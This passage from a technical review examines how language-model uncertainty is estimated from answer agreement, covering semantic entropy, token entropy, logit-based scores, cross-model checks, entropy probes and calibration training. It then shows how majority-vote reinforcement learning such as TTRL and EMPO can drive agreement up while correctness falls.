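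For Mistral, the rate was 1.0% with the letter rule but 78% with embeddings on a subset of 50 questions, so the differences between families may partly reflect how much each model's wording varies. A second embedding model gave 92% on the same 50 questions, which Liu takes as independent confirmation. But the two embedding models' group counts for each question were almost uncorrelated (0.03), which suggests that at least one of them measures meaning poorly here.

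Answer length also affects the single-group rate. The main experiments cut answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%. Longer answers have more room for real differences in content, but they also share fewer of their letter pairs, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

Liu also reports that sampling-based methods have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the single-group questions, but this is true by definition because those questions all get the same score. The more informative result is that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55, depending on the equivalence rule, on Qwen's answers to all the TruthfulQA questions tested.

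### Uncertainty within a single answer

Ten answers can agree even when the model gave substantial probability to other tokens while generating them. Token entropy measures this uncertainty by averaging the entropy of the next-token probabilities over one answer. On the questions where all of Qwen's answers fell into one group, Liu found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, slightly better than chance. In half of TruthfulQA's subject categories, its AUROC was 0.395, worse than chance, because entropy tended to be lower when the model was wrong. Sorting the categories by how well token entropy worked exaggerates the difference between them, although Liu used separate data to reduce this problem.

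Token entropy did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with an AUROC of up to 0.724. But response length reached 0.849, and adding token entropy to it brought almost no improvement. The system answered 84.4% of all the problems correctly. If it answered only the half with the lowest entropy, 93.2% of its answers would be right, compared with 96.0% for the half with the shortest responses. Liu regards length as a sign of difficulty rather than a true measure of uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, length was close to chance at finding errors.

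Tan and colleagues tested several scores separately on consistent and scattered errors. They combined each kind of error with an equal number of correct answers. They trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

| Score | Consistent errors | Scattered errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
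| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy's results follow largely from how the researchers chose the errors. They selected the consistent errors for being unanimous, so *w* is 1 and the ceiling is r/2, or at most 0.5. The slightly higher values presumably arise because the score used a different set of samples. Selection also affects the other column, where choosing errors with some disagreement makes the score look better.

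The other scores don't measure agreement between samples, so their drop is more informative. Average token probability was barely useful on consistent errors, and even the probes did worse on them. The model's state therefore contains some evidence of these errors, but it seems to contain less than it does of other errors.

*Semantic Energy* looks for this evidence in the logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. If two candidate tokens have logits of 20 and 18 on one question and 12 and 10 on another, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 both times. The method assumes that a higher level reflects more training on similar material, and uses it as a sign of confidence. For a meaning group C among n sampled answers, the uncertainty is

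U(C) = −(1/n) Σ [(1/T) Σ z(sₜ)]

The outer sum runs over the answers *s* in the group, the inner sum runs over the T tokens of each answer, and z(sₜ) is the logit of the token that the model chose. If all five sampled answers agree, U is −20 when their tokens have an average logit of 20 and −12 when the average is 12. The higher U indicates more uncertainty, but semantic entropy is zero in both cases. A group with only three of the five answers and an average logit of 20 also has a U of −12, because U depends on group size.

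On unanimous questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two question sets. Over all questions, it beat semantic entropy by 0.03 to 0.06. The gain is modest, and it isn't clear that it comes from the logits. The main comparison was with semantic entropy, which any informative score would beat on unanimous questions, rather than with ordinary token probabilities.

The theory behind the method also has a gap. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so the loss doesn't train the model to raise its logits on familiar questions. *Semantic Energy* acknowledges that logits behave like energy only because of indirect constraints, such as how developers initialise and regularise the network. The method also needs access to logits, so it can't be used with commercial models that don't release even token probabilities.

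Semantic Energy's average gain on unanimous questions was 13 percentage points, which gives an AUROC of 0.634. Liu misreads this as a relative gain of 13%, which gives 0.565, and so concludes that token entropy does about as well without the extra samples. The two studies also used different models and questions, so neither figure shows which score is better.

### Rewording the question

A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to one wording of a question may answer another wording differently. A system could write five versions of the question, draw two answers to each, and group all ten answers by meaning. If the original wording always produces "Sydney", the entropy is 0. If the reworded questions produce six answers of "Sydney" and four of "Canberra", it rises to 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to rephrased questions as a form of cross-examination,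 but they didn't test the idea.

Experiments by Simhi and colleagues provide indirect evidence that comparing wordings could reveal many confident errors. The researchers used two different introductions to the same kind of question. One was the child's request for help, and the other described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. When the researchers measured certainty by semantic entropy, only 7% to 27% of the confident errors were confident errors with both introductions. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 3% to 11%, so the confident errors were not just noise.

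This evidence covers only questions the model could answer correctly in their plain form. If the model has learned a misconception, every wording may produce the same wrong answer, and the entropy stays at zero. Rewording can also cause false alarms. Simhi and colleagues' introductions turned right answers into wrong ones, so disagreement between wordings shows that an answer is fragile but doesn't show that the original was wrong. A careless rewording may also change the question's meaning, so different answers could both be right.

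### Comparing different models

Another model may not share the first one's mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine a model's agreement with itself and its agreement with other models:

own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

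cross-model term = total uncertainty − own uncertainty

Suppose one model always answers "Sydney" and four others always answer "Canberra". If two answers have a similarity of 1 when they name the same city and 0 otherwise, the first model's own uncertainty is 0 and the cross-model term is 1, so the total uncertainty is 1. The total doesn't depend on how well the model agrees with itself, because its self-agreement cancels out when the two terms are added.

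Hamidieh and colleagues tested five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. The cross-model term separated right from wrong answers best when a model's own answers agreed most, which is where semantic entropy fails. Total uncertainty also predicted errors better than a model's own uncertainty when both used ten answers. The cross-model term was most informative for tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

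A second model can help without generating any answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has the second model read the first model's answer once, then computes a score from the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. Low probabilities suggest an error. Tan and colleagues instead train a probe on the second model's internal state as it reads the answer, and combine the probe's output with that of the original probe. This raised AUROC on consistent errors by 0.08 on average in the tests with a new question set.

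Part of that gain may come from using a more capable model, since the second model was larger than the first in every main test. When Tan and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to check a 7-billion-parameter one, the best combination did not use the smaller model's probe. Models with 3 billion parameters also helped, but by only 0.01 to 0.02.

A second model can reveal more of the first model's errors when the two share fewer of them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 500 questions and 100 of them are wrong. A second model repeats 10 of those errors and gives wrong answers to 80 of the 400 questions that the first model got right. Flagging the answers on which the two models disagree then catches 90 of the first model's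 errors, along with 80 of its correct answers. Of the 330 answers on which they agree, only 3% are wrong, compared with 20% of the original 500.

If the second model repeated 60 of the errors instead, 16% of the agreed answers would still be wrong. Other pairs may share more errors than Qwen and Llama did, since the Llama model was five times as large and could probably answer many of the questions that Qwen got wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues recommend using models from different developers, so that their mistakes differ, and of similar ability, so that weaker models don't cause too many false alarms. But developers often train on much of the same text. If that text repeats a popular falsehood, all the models may repeat it too, and the cross-model term will be zero.

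## Predicting agreement without sampling and training models on it

A developer can sample ten answers to each question in a training set once, then train a less compute-intensive system to predict how much the answers agree. Developers have also rewarded models during training for giving answers that agree. Unlike prediction, this changes the model's answers, so high agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right.

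### Reading semantic entropy from a single run

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained small classifiers to predict from one hidden state whether the model's semantic entropy would be high:

1. The model answers a question by always taking the most probable token, and the software stores the hidden state at one layer and one token.
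2. The model answers ten more times at temperature 1, and the software computes discrete semantic entropy.
3. The software labels each question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that makes the entropies within each class as similar as possible. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 2.30, the cut-off falls between 0.33 and 1.61.
4. A logistic regression learns weights *w* and *b* that predict the label from the hidden state *h*:

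P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

None of these steps requires the correct answers, so the probe can be trained on any set of questions. Once trained, it needs only one run of the model per question.

The researchers read the hidden state either at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, or at the last token of the answer. Reading it before the answer lets a system refuse a question or look up the answer without generating any text. Probes that used the state after the answer separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and those that used the state before it did only slightly worse. Some of the best results came from BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these can have few different meanings, so a probe can do well there just by recognising the type of question.

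Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained without such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also compared the entropy probes with accuracy probes, which learn from answers marked right or wrong. The two differed by less than 3 points of AUROC on average for each model when detecting wrong answers to familiar kinds of question. The entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher on question sets missing from the training data, possibly because an accuracy probe learns which subjects the model happened to do well on in the training set. Neither kind of probe did as well as semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers.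 All five models date from before 2025.

An entropy probe also misses the errors that entropy itself misses. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, step 3 labels the question "low", and the probe learns to treat it as safe. An accuracy probe can learn to flag such errors, as Tan and colleagues' probes did to some extent.

Most later probes predict correctness. Han, Band and colleagues, in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, report that probes reading a single long answer performed about as well as methods that need many samples. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses the same two reading points, before and after the answer, to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. The "semantic entropy probe" in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, is trained on answers labeled correct or hallucinated, so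 it is an accuracy probe despite its name.

### Training a model to state its uncertainty

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state the probability that its answer is wrong. Only one of their three steps needs correct answers.

| Step | What happens | Correct answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | The model answers each question several times, and the software computes the von Neumann entropy of the answers' embeddings | No |
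| Convert | Platt scaling turns the entropy into a probability of error | Yes, for a separate set of questions |
| Train | The model learns to state this probability | No |

The last step uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. If the model states an uncertainty of *u* and the target is *u\**, the reward is

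R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − u\*|)

With a target of 0.30, the model earns a reward of 0.80 for stating 0.50 and the maximum of 0.95 for stating anything from 0.25 to 0.35. The model is given the question and its earlier answer, writes a sentence or two on why the answer might be right or wrong, and then states a number. Training changes only a small add-on to the model. The software can activate the add-on after the model has answered, so the answers stay the same.

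The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They did not train on GSM8K. They compared their method with a reward based on the Brier score, which requires every training answer to be marked right or wrong.

| Training | ECE, factual | AUROC, factual | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, number only | 41.99% | 0.519 | 32.22% | 0.538 |
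| None, with reflection | 34.17% | 0.662 | 22.25% | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 15.70% | 0.834 | 33.28% | 0.669 |
| Entropy-based targets | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.15% | 0.667 |

The second row is the fairer baseline because the trained models also reflect before giving a number. Compared with the Brier reward, the entropy-based targets improved calibration but not ranking. On GSM8K, the stated uncertainties were close to the true error rates on average but separated right answers from wrong ones rather poorly. The low calibration error on GSM8K comes from one model on one new question set, and it may not hold elsewhere, since mappings often failed on new questions in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

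The targets can't identify consistent errors either, because they depend only on the entropy.

### Rewarding agreement

Agreement can also serve as the reward for the answers themselves. In entropy-minimised policy optimisation (EMPO), which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, introduced, each sampled answer earns the share of its meaning group. For the ten sotorasib answers split six, three and one, each "G12C" answer earns 0.6, each "G12D" answer 0.3 and the "EGFR" answer 0.1. The software then subtracts the average reward, 0.46, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.18:

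| Answer | Reward | Relative to the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G12C | 0.6 | +0.78 |
| G12D | 0.3 | −0.89 |
| EGFR | 0.1 | −2.00 |

The training makes "G12C" more likely and the other answers less likely, and would do so even if "G12D" were correct. The average reward is the probability that two random answers agree, so the method raises this probability directly and lowers semantic entropy only indirectly, although both are at their best when all the answers agree. Zhang and colleagues skip questions with very high entropy, where the largest group is unreliable, and those with very low entropy, where more training could cause overconfidence.

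*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which uses a simpler reward of 1 for answers that match the majority and 0 for the rest. It trains the model on the test questions without their correct answers. The reported gains were large for both methods.

| Method and model | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five mathematics sets | 30.7% | 48.1% |
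| EMPO, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 50.1% |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On the mathematics sets, EMPO did about as well as training with correct answers, which reached 46.8%.

Some of these gains probably come from learning how to present an answer. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 46.8% on MMLU-Pro, most of the way to EMPO's 50.1%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the untrained mathematics model caught up with and sometimes passed the trained versions when each had many attempts at a problem. They conclude that the training mainly helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

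### Why wrong majorities can still help

When TTRL started on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose a model attempts Henry's cycling problem ten times and answers 40 three times, the correct 25 once, and six other wrong numbers once each. The majority answer is 40, so TTRL wrongly rewards those three solutions and wrongly gives the correct one no reward. But it correctly gives the other six no reward. Zuo and colleagues call such cases lucky hits.

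Lucky hits depend on wrong answers being scattered. If nine of the ten solutions gave 40 and one gave the correct answer, 25, every reward would be wrong. A high rate of correct rewards can also be misleading. In the first example, the only answer the training encourages is wrong.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers another explanation. Each training step combines updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. Updates from correct majorities tend to share a direction, while those from wrong majorities point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. On five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error.

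The errors cancel only if they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random didn't change the direction of the average update, but when the researchers chose which rewards to flip by solution length, the cosine between the original and new directions fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority rewards to fail on widely shared misconceptions, and when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate.

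Even with unrelated errors, rewarding majority answers over a whole run improved accuracy less than rewarding correct answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with rewards based on the correct answers.

### When a wrong majority takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens to a single question. If the majority answer has probability *p*, training on it until the reward can rise no further would give it the probability

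p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real updates are smaller, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches one whether or not it is correct.

When two answers start out nearly tied, chance can decide which one wins. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token. The first few votes can put either answer ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. In one simulated case, the answer that started second won 30% of the runs. The researchers treated a question as decided once an answer reached a probability of 0.95. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer took over in any of them. Two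 training runs could therefore leave the same model almost certain of different answers to the same question.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during TTRL. Across three models and two problem sets, performance got worse on 21.6% of the problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them.

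The Llama model's average accuracy on MATH-500 nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it had completely lost the ability to solve 53.8% of the problems, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%, so many of the losses must have been partial. Still, average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many problems. Lin and colleagues propose tracking how often a problem's majority answer changes, and reducing or skipping updates on problems that look likely to settle on a wrong answer. This raised Llama's average accuracy over four problem sets from 24.1% with ordinary TTRL to 29.2%.

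Long training on many questions is riskier than short training on a few. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with majority rewards at first did as well as training with correct answers, but accuracy later fell while agreement kept rising. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for the 600 steps tested, while training on 512 or more did not. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority rewards also failed in prolonged training for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

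Outside checks can prevent some of these failures. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method that checks the majority answer in the proof language Lean. Training with this method gave an average accuracy of 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 for training with correct answers. In another study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

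### What agreement shows after such training

In two experiments, He and colleagues found that this training can make a model's answers agree whether or not they are correct. In the first, they trained the model on 32 randomly chosen problems, and its answers became nearly unanimous and mostly stayed correct. In the second, they used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Agreement again rose towards one, but after 100 steps none of the majority answers was correct. Semantic entropy would be close to zero in both cases. The second model still improved on other mathematics tests, so a gain in general accuracy doesn't show that agreement is trustworthy on the training questions.

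In larger runs, agreement rose while correctness fell. *Checking the Checkers* reports one run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. In another, the accuracy of the sampled solutions fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

The score can become less reliable even while a model is improving. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the share of solutions that matched the majority was initially 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Training on majority votes widened this gap to 15 points, while rewarding correct answers kept it between 9 and 10. After majority-vote training, agreement still carried information about correctness, but it overstated accuracy by more than before. A correction fitted to the original model would leave about 6 points of the new gap.

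Refitting that correction on newly marked answers can repair calibration, but it can't restore the ranking of right answers above wrong ones if training has removed it. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 60 of 100 questions, each with a top-group share of 0.8, and wrong on the other 40, each with a share of 0.4. Agreement separates right from wrong perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. If training corrects ten of the wrong answers and makes the model unanimous on every question, accuracy rises to 70%, but every answer now has a share of 1 and the AUROC falls to 0.5.
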